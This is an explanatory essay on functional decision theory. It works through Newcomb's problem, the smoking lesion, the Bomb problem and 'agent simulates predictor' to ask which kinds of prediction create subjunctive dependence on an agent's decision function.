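# Which kinds of prediction create subjunctive dependence

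## Newcomb's problem and the meaning of subjunctive dependence

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent regards her decision as the output of a mathematical function and picks the output that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a replacement for the two established theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). The three theories lead to different choices mostly when somebody has predicted what the agent will do and has already acted on the prediction. An FDT agent treats such a prediction as varying with her decision if it depends on her decision function in the right way, which can be hard to determine.

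The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. Nothing can now change the contents.

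| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor has been right 99% of the time. That figure has to hold separately for people who take one box and people who take both. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor who always predicts "two boxes" is right 99% of the time without any skill, and everyone who takes one box finds it empty. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) therefore makes equal accuracy for both groups a condition of the problem.

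### Three calculations

An agent who follows CDT chooses the act with the best causal effects. The opaque box is already full or already empty, so she gives it the same chance p of being full whatever she does. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so she takes both boxes. Neal retells an illustration of this that goes back to Nozick, in which a friend stands behind the boxes, can see into the open back of the opaque one, and hopes she takes both whether it is full or empty.

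An agent who follows EDT chooses the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. She asks how likely the box is to be full given that she one-boxes, and how likely given that she two-boxes:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she one-boxes, at least if she is not already certain which choice she will make. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly give the first figure in their passage on EDT as $999,000, but they use the correct number later.) One-boxers often ask two-boxers, "Why ain'cha rich?" Two-boxers usually reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, each of whom still passed up $1,000.

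*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) describes EDT and CDT in statistical terms. EDT compares the average utility of people who in fact perform each act, while CDT compares the averages that would result if an outside intervention made everybody perform one act or the other.

An FDT agent starts from her decision function, the mapping from what she believes, wants and observes to what she does. She asks what would happen if this function returned "one-box" and what would happen if it returned "two-box". On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the predictor used an accurate model of that function, so the agent lets the prediction vary with the output. She again expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing, so she one-boxes. She need not believe that her choice sends a signal into the past. She disagrees with CDT about what to hold fixed while she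 imagines choosing differently. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the CDT agent to someone who imagines a working calculator showing 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum stays at 7336.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal and later published his objections, rejects that comparison. He holds in *On Functional Decision Theory* that someone who considers taking one box simply considers a situation in which her decision function outputs one-boxing. He sees nothing impossible in that situation, where the box stays as it was.

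### The smoking lesion

Nothing so far distinguishes FDT from EDT, but the smoking lesion, a problem from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, does. In its imaginary world, smoking correlates with fatal lung cancer but does not cause it. Instead, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and the cancer, which develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000, and she cannot observe whether she has the lesion.

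Yudkowsky and Soares reuse their Newcomb figures for a case in which smoking replaces two-boxing and cancer replaces the empty box. A naive EDT agent values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, so she refrains. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking doesn't change her risk of cancer. Neal knows of nobody who denies that smoking is the right choice here. Sjölander classifies the case as confounding, the statistical term for a correlation that a common cause produces.

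An FDT agent smokes too. Because the lesion changes what people like, the problem involves two decision functions, one for agents who love smoking and one for agents who do not, and the agent cannot tell which she is running. Let q be her probability of having the lesion. This probability is the same whether she supposes that the smoking-lover's function returns "smoke" or "refrain", so the cancer terms cancel. Smoking therefore has the higher expected value by q × $1,000, the value of smoking multiplied by the probability that she is running the smoking-lover's function.

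Yudkowsky and Soares let the prediction vary with the agent's decision but hold the cancer fixed because the predictor built a model of the agent and reasoned about it, while no such process caused the cancer. They also give an argument that a CDT agent can accept. Suppose she is offered two binding contracts, one to take a single box, which takes effect before the prediction, and one never to smoke, which takes effect before the cancer spreads. She would sign the one-boxing contract because it would cause the predictor to expect one-boxing, but she would refuse the no-smoking contract because it would not affect the cancer. So by her own reasoning, the two problems differ in a way that matters to a decision.

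The example has well-known defects, and Yudkowsky and Soares advise philosophers to abandon it. An agent who notices her craving for a cigarette already has the bad news, so smoking adds none, even under EDT (the "tickle defence"). Neal repairs the case by supposing that everybody craves cigarettes equally and that the lesion works on the decision rule people use, so a craving is no evidence of the lesion. Neal thinks FDT should still recommend smoking, because any other people who share the agent's function are irrelevant to her own risk. In the repaired case, the lesion affects the agent's reasoning itself, but whether she has it still does not depend on what she concludes.

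### Calculators, a scribe and a representation

Yudkowsky and Soares use *subjunctive dependence* to mean that an event would have been different had a decision function's output been different. They explain the idea mainly with examples of calculators.

Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe each compute 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure what the other shows, although no signal passes between them. The calculators would agree even without a shared history that could explain the match. For example, humans might have built one, and aliens who discovered arithmetic independently might have built the other at the opposite end of the universe. The inference isn't certain, because a cosmic ray might upset one of the circuits, but an occasional error doesn't remove the link between them.

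The next example is a scribe in Paris who watches a calculator and writes down what it displays. If it had displayed a different number, she would have written a different number. What she writes depends causally on the calculator's output, and it also depends subjunctively on that output, because Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence.

The Parisian calculator and a calculator in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the scribe had bought a green one instead, the calculator in Tokyo would still be pink, so the two colours are merely correlated. When an FDT agent compares her options, she imagines her act changing while any event that is merely correlated with it stays the same.

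Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor in Newcomb's problem builds a "representation" of the agent, which may be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, and bases her prediction on its properties. If the agent is deterministic and the representation is perfect, the prediction always matches the act. If either condition fails, the dependence weakens but does not vanish, and they give no general rule for how much remains. Their list of representations is broad, since a simulation goes through the agent's reasoning step by step, while a page of notes does not and could as easily record where the agent grew up as how the agent thinks.

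### The dependence graph is an input

To turn the idea into a procedure, Yudkowsky and Soares borrow the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each node in such a graph stands for a variable, and arrows show which variables affect which. To evaluate an option, the agent sets one node by hand, recomputes everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest alone. A CDT agent sets the node for her physical act. No arrow leads from the act to the prediction, so the opaque box keeps its old probability of being full. An FDT agent sets a node for the output of her decision function, and from that node one arrow leads to her act and another to the prediction, which in turn determines what is in the box. In symbols, she chooses the act a that maximises

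E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)),

where V is the value of the outcome, P her probabilities, G the graph, x what she has observed, and "do" marks the setting of a node by hand.

The formula's answer depends on the graph G, which is one of its inputs. If G has no arrow from the function to the prediction, the same formula yields two-boxing, and the formula doesn't specify when to draw that arrow. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this gap. Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive arrows, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, also begin their analysis of Newcomb's problem by assuming that the prediction depends in some way on the agent's algorithm. They add in a note that the theory still needs a general account of when this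 is so, though an agent can infer some of it from her conditional probabilities.

More data about predictors would not be enough to fill the gap, because what a function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the agent's function returns one-boxing, it is as impossible for it to return two-boxing as for 6288 + 1048 to have a different sum. This difficulty is easy to miss in the pink calculator example, because the scribe could have bought a green calculator. Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to compute probabilities under an impossible supposition. When mathematicians suppose something false, they derive a contradiction, from which anything follows, including that the box is full and that it is empty. Schwarz would rather have the agent suppose that she is the kind of agent who one-boxes, which is at least possible.

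Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an open conjecture were false. The comparison helps only partly, since nobody yet knows whether an open conjecture is true, while an FDT agent may already know what her function returns. Yudkowsky and Soares had also considered a proposal similar to Schwarz's, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They argue that this makes the problem no easier, because she would still have to say which predictors would have forecast differently as a result, a question any version of the theory has to answer.

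### A strict reading and a broad reading

The paper's wording supports two answers. On the strict reading, a prediction depends on the agent's function only if the predictor, or something the predictor uses, computes that same function. The paper's nearest thing to a formal definition is that when "two physical systems are computing the same function", their behaviours subjunctively depend on it. Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, reads the definition this way, as describing two decision processes that involve the same calculation. The strict reading also covers the scribe, who does no arithmetic, if we add that whatever a computing system's output goes on to cause also depends on the function. The million in the box depends on the agent's function in this way, because a model of the agent returns "one-box" and the predictor believes it and fills the box. If a predictor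 never goes through anything like the agent's reasoning, then on this reading her prediction doesn't depend on the agent's function, however good her record.

On the broad reading, anything that would vary with the output counts as subjunctively dependent on it, whatever the mechanism. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the notion with the intuition that "predictor-like things" depend on the agent's future action and "lesion-like things" do not, which does not refer to shared computation. They also remark that Newcomb's predictor "is not literally implementing the same decision function" as the agent, but has an accurate mental representation of it. A strict reader has to reply that the representation does the computing for the predictor, which is easy to accept if the representation is a simulation but harder if it is notes on scratch paper.

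Levinstein and Soares lean further towards the broad reading. In the problem that gives their paper its title, Death predicts the agent's movements perfectly and has decided in advance whether to wait for her in Damascus or in Aleppo. He might make his prediction by running a copy of her decision procedure, or by consulting an appointment book that lists where she will be, with no understanding of how she thinks. They write that a reliable Death's decision depends on the output of her algorithm "regardless of the means he employs".

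But Levinstein and Soares do not treat a good record as enough. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people two-box, that the agent has blue eyes, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. Levinstein and Soares hold that an FDT agent who knows this will see no dependence and will two-box. For this to be consistent with the appointment book case, "reliable" must mean that the forecast would still have been right had the agent's function returned something else, not just that it is usually right. The forecast from eye colour would have been wrong, since her eyes would have been blue either way, whereas the book is stipulated to have had a different entry. The distinction is reasonable, but it assumes the counterfactual that a theory of dependence ought to supply. We therefore cannot use it to work out whether a given predictor is like the book or like the one that looks at eye colour unless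 we already know.

Each reading creates a problem for FDT. Neal asks what FDT recommends when a predictor sorts people into categories without modelling anyone. If the FDT agent two-boxes, she usually gets $1,000, like any CDT agent, and FDT loses the main argument in its favour, that its followers get rich. If she one-boxes, she must imagine that strangers' past choices would have been different had her own function returned something else, which Neal calls "a rather extravagant hypothetical". Neal does not take the question further. Writers sympathetic to FDT have tried to define dependence precisely. A proposal in a discussion of *Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* defines it as a correlation that changing the agent's source code would not destroy. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* defines it as a match between processes that the agent can find and exploit.

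### The probability shift

The choice between the readings comes down to a single number. Let P₁ be the probability that the opaque box is full if the decision function outputs one-boxing, and P₂ the probability that it is full if the function outputs two-boxing. For an FDT agent,

- one-boxing is worth P₁ × $1,000,000;
- two-boxing is worth P₂ × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

The probability shift, Δ, is P₁ − P₂. Subtracting one line from the other shows that she should one-box exactly when Δ × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, that is, when Δ exceeds 0.001.

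The predictor's accuracy alone does not determine Δ. Suppose a predictor is right 99% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. If the forecast depends wholly on the agent's function, Δ is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and one-boxing is better by $979,000. If the forecast merely correlates with her choice, Δ is 0 and two-boxing is better by $1,000, even though 99% of two-boxers find the opaque box empty. Only an FDT agent has to know how the predictor works, because an EDT agent uses the statistical difference of 0.98 in both cases and a CDT agent, as the theory is usually understood, uses 0 in both.

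The threshold is so low that a predictor right just over 50.05% of the time would clear it, if all of that accuracy came from dependence. A small probability of dependence can also be enough. For an agent who is unsure which graph describes her situation, Levinstein and Soares weight each graph by its probability. Suppose she gives probability c to the graph in which the 99% forecast depends wholly on her function, and 1 − c to the graph in which it does not depend on it. Her overall Δ is then 0.98c, and she should one-box once c exceeds about 0.00102. This weighting suits an agent who does not know whether the predictor ran a simulation or looked at her eyes. It is less clear that it suits an agent who knows exactly what the predictor did and is unsure only whether it counts as dependence, since no further fact about the predictor would settle her doubt.

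## A predictor that simulates or analyses the agent's reasoning

The probability shift is easiest to work out when the predictor runs a complete simulation of the agent. Suppose the agent is a deterministic computer program. Before filling the opaque box, the predictor copies the program and runs the copy on the same description of the boxes that the agent will later receive. She puts in the million if and only if the copy outputs "one-box". The copy returns whatever the agent's function returns, so the box is certain to be full if the function returns one-boxing and certain to be empty if it returns two-boxing. So P₁ is 1, P₂ is 0 and Δ is 1, its highest possible value, and one-boxing is better by $999,000. The strict and broad readings of subjunctive dependence agree here, because the copy computes the same function as the agent.

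Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper with a similar case without a predictor. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. An FDT agent cooperates because she expects the same reasoning to lead to the same choice in both rooms.

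David Lewis argued in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, retells the argument: Newcomb's problem needs only some process that could serve to predict the agent, and watching a replica of her choose is such a process. Barnett infers that a decision theory should count predictors as relevant exactly when it counts simulations as relevant. The replica example doesn't establish this, because a replica's choice can serve as a prediction without every good prediction coming from something like a replica.

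Even a perfect simulation creates subjunctive dependence only if it receives the same input as the agent. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* considers an agent who can detect whether she is inside the simulation. Her best plan is to one-box if simulated and two-box if real, which earns the real agent $1,001,000. The simulation runs the same decision function as the real agent but on a different input, so the prediction does not depend on what the function returns for the real boxes.

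### Removing detail from the model

A full simulation of a person would include much that is irrelevant to Newcomb's problem. Soares describes a more limited predictor in his notes on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith had imagined an agent with an exact copy far away, who can make the copy draw any picture she likes by drawing it herself. Soares imagines a Newcomb predictor called Omicron, who cannot work out what the agent would draw but can easily work out whether the agent will one-box.

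In Soares's view, Omicron's reasoning contains the person's decision algorithm, which is much smaller than the whole person. A predictor who reasons accurately about the result of that algorithm instantiates it "in the relevant sense". He compares two calculations. One person checks whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the answer. Later, somebody else checks whether 1331 is prime, and has to test division by 7 along the way. The bet depends on the result of the step the two calculations share, though it would be odd to say that the longer calculation was responsible for the bet. For the same reason, Soares prefers to say that the algorithm, rather than the person, controls what Omicron puts in the box.

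Δ therefore stays at 1 as long as Omicron leaves out nothing that would affect the choice. If the agent decides purely by comparing expected payoffs, a model without her childhood memories will predict the same choice as a full simulation, whichever choice that is. *Pragmatic FDT* likewise requires a match only over the part of the process that bears on the decision. For example, two negotiators from the same culture may respond alike to a low offer even if they have nothing else in common.

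Suppose next that the predictor reads the agent's program and proves that it will return "one-box", without running any model. Similarly, one can show that 6288 + 1048 is even by looking at the last digits, without working out the sum. A valid proof of what the program returns is still a way of computing the agent's function, because a mathematical function consists of what it returns for each input, not the steps that lead there. Bubble sort and quicksort, for example, are two methods of putting a list in order that compute the same function by very different steps.

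Barnett's reconstruction of subjunctive dependence covers this predictor explicitly. Barnett finds no strict definition in Yudkowsky and Soares and suggests that B depends on A in any of three situations:

- A and B are physical events, and A causes B.
- A states what the agent's decision function returns for some input, and B is a logical consequence of A.
- A states what the function returns, and B describes the agent's resulting act.

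If the program returns "one-box", it follows logically that a sound and thorough search for a proof of its output will return "one-box". The prediction therefore depends on the function under the clause about logical consequences, and Δ is again 1.

But the same clause allows far too many consequences, which is one reason Barnett rejects FDT. Schwarz also objects that, since anything follows from a contradiction, the agent could deduce that any option her function does not return would pay a billion dollars. A proof-based account must therefore limit which consequences she may use.

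Some evidence suggests that reasoning by proof can work between agents who differ. *Pragmatic FDT* cites research on games between programs that can read each other's code. In early versions, programs cooperated only with exact duplicates of themselves. Barasz and colleagues (2014) built agents that decide whether to cooperate based on what they can prove about each other, and these can cooperate even when their code differs.

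An expert who analyses a human brain has no program to read and probably cannot prove anything. She might trace how the agent weighs the arguments for each choice and conclude that the case for one-boxing will win. Or she might notice some feature that one-boxers usually have. The two methods could be equally accurate, so accuracy does not distinguish them. Carlsmith suggested to Soares that a prediction has to be sensitive to the choice, since a predictor who tossed a coin and happened to be right would not count. Soares agreed. His own test is whether the predictor took the relevant considerations about the agent into account and reasoned validly from them. The expert who traces the agent's reasoning passes this test, while the expert who relies on a typical feature does not. If the expert who traces the reasoning is right 99% of the time whichever choice the function returns, Δ is 0.98,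 as it would be for an equally reliable simulation.

### Aaronson's argument that prediction requires a copy

However, Omicron may be impossible. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that to reliably predict which boxes a person will choose, a predictor would have to be able to predict everything else about them. He imagines standing before the boxes and recalling a disliked counsellor called Andrew, a summer camp called Camp Kirkville and a hidden candy bar. The three names have 27 letters together, an odd number, so he decides to take one box. Because an agent could base her choice on any memory, a reliable predictor would need access to all of them. Aaronson calls the problem "you-complete", by analogy with problems in computer science that are as hard as any in their class. He also defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future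 behaviour, so by his definition such a predictor is running another copy of you.

A commenter objected that the predictor only has to forecast the choice of boxes, which might involve a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that his argument addressed exactly this point, since the agent could make that small part depend on the rest. Another commenter doubted that people can base a decision on any aspect of their experience they like, because their computing power is limited. Aaronson then said more carefully that the predictor must be able to predict the choice and anything else the choice might be sensitive to.

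In that form the claim is hard to dispute, but it no longer rules out Omicron. Some people's choices may be sensitive to the letters in a counsellor's name, and others' may not. An agent who wants the million also has little reason to make herself hard to predict. Aaronson himself shows that tossing a coin does not help her. If she one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor fills the box with the same probability, her expected payoff is

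$1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p),

which is highest when p is 1. The predictor needs to know only p, and does not have to foresee how the coin will land.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a predictor who needs even less, only the knowledge that the agent follows FDT. An FDT agent's argument for one-boxing is short, so anyone with that knowledge can work through it and reach the same conclusion. One of Aaronson's commenters similarly argued that if Aaronson's own solution became famous, a predictor could check whether a person knew and accepted it.

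How much detail a predictor needs therefore depends on the agent. Soares says that when somebody is still wavering between CDT and a theory like FDT, much more about her affects the choice, including her personality and whichever argument she heard last. For her, "the algorithm" and "the person" are nearly the same thing, and a reliable predictor may need something close to Aaronson's copy. Omicron has much less to work out if the agent has settled on a simple rule.

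### Two explanations of one-boxing

Aaronson uses the copy to explain why one-boxing makes sense. If the predictor is running a copy of the agent, the agent cannot know whether she is the original or the copy. If she is the copy, her choice determines what goes into the box through ordinary causation. We can call this the "I may be the simulation" explanation.

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* develops this idea within CDT. The agent assigns 50% probability to being the simulation, and does not know what her counterpart chooses or whether the real box is full.

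- If she is the simulation, one-boxing fills the box, which makes her real counterpart $1,000,000 richer than two-boxing would.
- If she is the real agent, the contents are already fixed, and one-boxing costs her $1,000.

One-boxing is then worth $750,250 on average and two-boxing $250,750. One-boxing would still be worth more if the probability of being the simulation were just above 1 in 1,001. The argument relies only on the agent's uncertainty about where it is and involves no subjunctive dependence. A commenter on the post compares this uncertainty to knowing that you descend from a famous person but not whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

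The post acknowledges two assumptions. The first is that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a simulator, which the post defends much as Aaronson does. The second is that a simulated agent would care about the real agent's money and not about her own brief existence. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog rejects the whole explanation, arguing that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and then an agent who knows she is conscious knows she is real. A commenter replied that if the agent can notice such a difference and act on it, the simulation will be a poor guide to what she does. That seems right for an agent who would let the difference change her choice, but we still need another explanation for an agent who knows she is real and one-boxes anyway.

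Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to one-box that applies even if the agent knows she is the original and not a simulation. She reasons that her decision function has one output for a given input, wherever and whenever it is computed, just as two distant calculators give the same answer to the same sum. If the predictor runs a full simulation, one-boxing is supported both by this "one output" explanation and by the explanation that the agent might be the simulation. If the predictor uses a proof or Omicron's short argument, only the "one output" explanation is available, unless any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person is itself conscious. One commenter has suggested this, but it is hard to believe of a proof that concerns only a choice between boxes.

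### Bomb

The Bomb problem separates the two explanations more clearly. William MacAskill devised it as a counterexample to FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to see which box she would choose, and put a bomb in Left if and only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note explaining that the prediction was Right and the bomb is therefore in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation or how future predictors treat her.

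According to MacAskill, FDT tells the agent to take Left. If her function returns Right, the predictor has almost certainly foreseen it, and she pays $100. If it returns Left, there is almost certainly no bomb and she pays nothing, but with a probability of 10⁻²⁴ she burns to death. Taking Left is therefore better unless she considers burning to death worse than losing $10²⁶. MacAskill finds this absurd, because she can see the bomb. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the one that brings the most.

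*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends taking Left on the grounds that the agent may be the simulation. The post argues that she is not certain what each option will bring, because the simulated agent sees the same things as the real one and cannot tell that she is simulated. When the simulated agent takes Left, nobody burns, and the real agent finds an empty box and saves $100.

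Whether this defence works depends on what the simulated agent saw, which MacAskill doesn't specify. A commenter on his essay distinguishes two versions. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, an agent who sees a bomb knows she is real. She would have taken an empty Left box, so she knows the predictor has made its one mistake. She should take Right, and the commenter thinks a theory like FDT also recommends this, since nobody predicted what she would do on seeing a bomb. If the simulated agent saw the bomb and the note, the defence is much stronger, because an agent disposed to take Left then sees the note in every simulation but in only one in a trillion trillion real cases.

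Even so, the defence requires her to care about her counterpart. The same commenter points out that a purely selfish agent could reason that if she is the simulation, she will cease to exist whatever she chooses, and if she is real, Left will kill her, so she would take Right.

A commenter on the 2025 post then proposed a variant in which the predictor deduces what the agent would do by carefully analysing her brain, without running a simulation. The agent now has no particular reason to think that there was ever a simulated version of her. Unless she is almost certain that the predictor secretly ran one, the "I may be the simulation" explanation gives her no reason to risk the bomb. FDT still recommends Left, because the bomb's presence still depends on what her function returns when she reads the note, with the same probabilities. Only the "one output" explanation supports that recommendation.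 Another commenter, when asked, said that FDT doesn't need any reasoning about simulations.

The "one output" explanation has to justify taking Left without relying on doubt about whether the bomb is real. Abram Demski, a researcher sympathetic to FDT, does this in his replies to MacAskill by judging the choice by the probabilities that held before the agent saw anything. By that standard, someone disposed to take Left does better in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. Complaining about the bomb afterwards is like losing a bet at very favourable odds and concluding that it was a bad bet.

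Unlike the gambler, however, MacAskill's agent still has a decision to make after learning that she has lost. This makes Bomb alone a poor test of dependence, because a reader may accept that the prediction depends on the agent's function and still think that she should act on what she now sees. Soares acknowledges that a theory could recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and two-boxing when both boxes are transparent, though he considers such a theory exploitable. In the ordinary problem, the opaque box stays closed while the agent chooses, so we can accept that brain analysis creates dependence without having to take Left in Bomb.

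### The objection from inexact models

In June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog raised an objection that applies even to the ordinary problem. A predictor who runs an algorithm presumably doesn't run exactly the agent's algorithm. Suppose the agent's algorithm in fact returns one-boxing. FDT's recommendation then depends on what the predictor's different algorithm would have returned in the impossible situation where the agent's returned two-boxing. According to Bentham's Bulldog, there is no fact about this, so FDT gives no recommendation unless the simulation is exact. If so, it gives no advice about Omicron or almost any other realistic predictor.

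One reply is that the agent can assume that her program, given her present input, returns "one-box", and deduce what the predictor must have concluded. She can then do the same for "two-box". She does not yet know which assumption is false, so neither is an obvious contradiction to her.

The commenter who gave this reply illustrates it with twins in a prisoner's dilemma. One is in a red room and runs on a program written in C. The other is in a blue room and runs on a program written in an invented language, identical to C except that capital and small letters have swapped meanings. The twin in the red room assumes that her program cooperates and imagines the complete record of that computation. If she exchanges "red" and "blue" throughout, the record is still a valid computation, so her program would also cooperate in a blue room. Translating a program between the two languages never changes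 what it does, so her twin cooperates too. The same reasoning shows that if she defects, her twin also defects. Δ is therefore 1, even though the twins have different code and different inputs.

The same reasoning deals with MacAskill's puzzle about two calculators, one of which shows a minus sign exactly when the other doesn't. He argues that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret the sign, so even for a simulation there is no fact about whether it runs the agent's algorithm. *Pragmatic FDT* answers that we don't need such a fact, because anybody who knows the rule for translating the displays can work out one display from the other.

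These replies succeed when a chain of valid steps leads from the agent's output to the predictor's conclusion. Omicron's simplified model can qualify if it includes every consideration that moves the agent. The objection has more force when the model merely resembles her. If an agent plays against her brother, who thinks somewhat as she does, assuming that she cooperates can at best make it more likely that he does. Bentham's Bulldog argues that once FDT relies on such probabilities, it turns into a version of EDT, because an agent's output is also evidence about her genes. Demski accepts part of this. FDT's supporters have so far obtained only a conditional probability, closer in spirit to EDT, from logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It behaves as FDT should in some problems but not all.

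## A predictor with less computing power than the agent

Omicron forecasts an agent's choice without being able to simulate her. The agent may be the more powerful reasoner, perhaps powerful enough to simulate Omicron and learn what is in the opaque box before she chooses. In April 2010, the computer scientist Gary Drescher turned this situation into a problem called "Agent simulates predictor", which he distilled from prisoner's dilemmas that Wei Dai and others had discussed. The LessWrong user cousin_it published it in 2011 in *Example decision theory problem*.

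The boxes and payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem. The predictor has too little computing power to run the agent, but reasons correctly about her in general terms. The agent has enough to run the predictor in full. Both know all this, and the argument then goes as follows:

1. The agent runs the predictor and learns the forecast.
2. She treats the forecast as a fixed fact, like anything else she has calculated.
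3. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty, so she takes both boxes, whatever the forecast was.
4. The predictor can follow steps 1 to 3 without running her, because they lead to the same choice under either forecast. The predictor therefore forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.

The agent ends up with $1,000. Had she ignored her advantage and one-boxed for reasons the predictor could follow, she would have had $1,000,000.

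The problem is consistent, since the agent takes both boxes and the predictor correctly forecasts that she will. One commenter on the post objected that it contradicts itself, because the predictor responds to the agent's choice while the agent assumes that the forecast would be the same whatever she chose. But that assumption is only part of her reasoning, so it doesn't make the problem itself inconsistent. The two also don't simulate each other forever, because the predictor reasons about the agent only in outline.

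Bargaining can have the same structure. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes a game in which a human and a machine each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human has heard that the machine is a superb predictor, and writes 9. The machine foresees this and writes 1, since any higher number would leave it with nothing. The machine gets $1 and the human gets $9, even though the machine is the better predictor, and Soares and Fallenstein find this result uncomfortable.

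### What the agent can prove

To make the argument exact, researchers have modelled both parties as programs that search for proofs. The agent in these models follows a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai's forerunner of FDT. As Soares and Fallenstein describe it, the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, searches for a proof that some option leads to each one, and takes the first option for which it finds such a proof. In this problem the outcomes, in order, are $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and nothing.

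A proof belongs to a formal system, a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Peano arithmetic is the standard system for whole numbers. It also yields theorems about programs, because one can encode a program and each step of its run as numbers. ZFC, the usual system for set theory, has stronger axioms and proves that Peano arithmetic is sound.

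In *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which the LessWrong user orthonormal wrote up from an idea of Jessica Taylor's, the predictor has stronger axioms but the agent has more deductive power. The post uses oracles, imaginary devices that immediately determine whether a program ever stops, but time limits make the idea easier to see. Suppose the predictor searches a limited number of ZFC proofs, fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent has only Peano arithmetic but can search for far longer.

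She can prove what is in the box, because a complete record of the predictor's search is a proof of its result. The result was two-boxing, so the box is empty. One-boxing therefore yields nothing and two-boxing yields $1,000, so she takes both boxes.

The agent can't prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If she could, she would find that proof before she considered $1,000, take one box, and get nothing. The statement she had proved would then be false, which cannot happen in a sound system. To prove that the box is full if she one-boxes, she would need to know that whatever the predictor proves about her is true, and Peano arithmetic cannot even prove that ZFC is consistent.

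The predictor needs only a short proof that the agent will take both boxes. If the box is full, the agent will find that out, prove that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, and take both. If it is empty, she will take both for the reason just given.

The result reverses if the agent instead has the stronger axioms and the predictor has the stronger powers of deduction. The agent can no longer find out the forecast by running the predictor, but she can prove that the forecast will be right. From that she proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, so she takes one box. The predictor proves that she will and puts the money in it. In both versions the predictor forecasts by looking for a proof about the agent, but in this one the agent can only trust the forecast, not calculate it.

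### Dependence relative to what the agent has computed

This forecast depends on the agent's decision function by the standards that applied to prediction by analysis, since the predictor validly derives what she will do from the reasons that move her. Before she runs the predictor, she can reason that a correct forecast will match her choice, so P₁ is 1, P₂ is 0 and Δ is 1. Afterwards she has a proof that the box is empty, so both probabilities are 0, Δ is 0, and two-boxing looks better by $1,000. Neither the predictor nor her decision function has changed in the meantime.

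This is awkward for the reply to the objection from inexact models, in which the agent assumes each output in turn and deduces what the predictor must have concluded. Here she deduces "empty" from both assumptions. FDT can still recommend one-boxing if she is given a graph with an arrow from her function to the forecast, because the formula then lets the forecast vary even though she knows what it is, as in Bomb. But she must then imagine a different result for a calculation she has just done correctly. If she has to deduce the arrows herself, she will no longer find the one from her function to the forecast.

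This case resembles Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent also knows the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein's remedy for that version is for the agent to choose a *policy*, a rule that assigns an act to each thing she might observe, as if she had not yet observed anything. The remedy doesn't help an agent who simulates her predictor, because she learned the prediction by reasoning rather than by observation, and a theory that disregards only observations still lets her use it.

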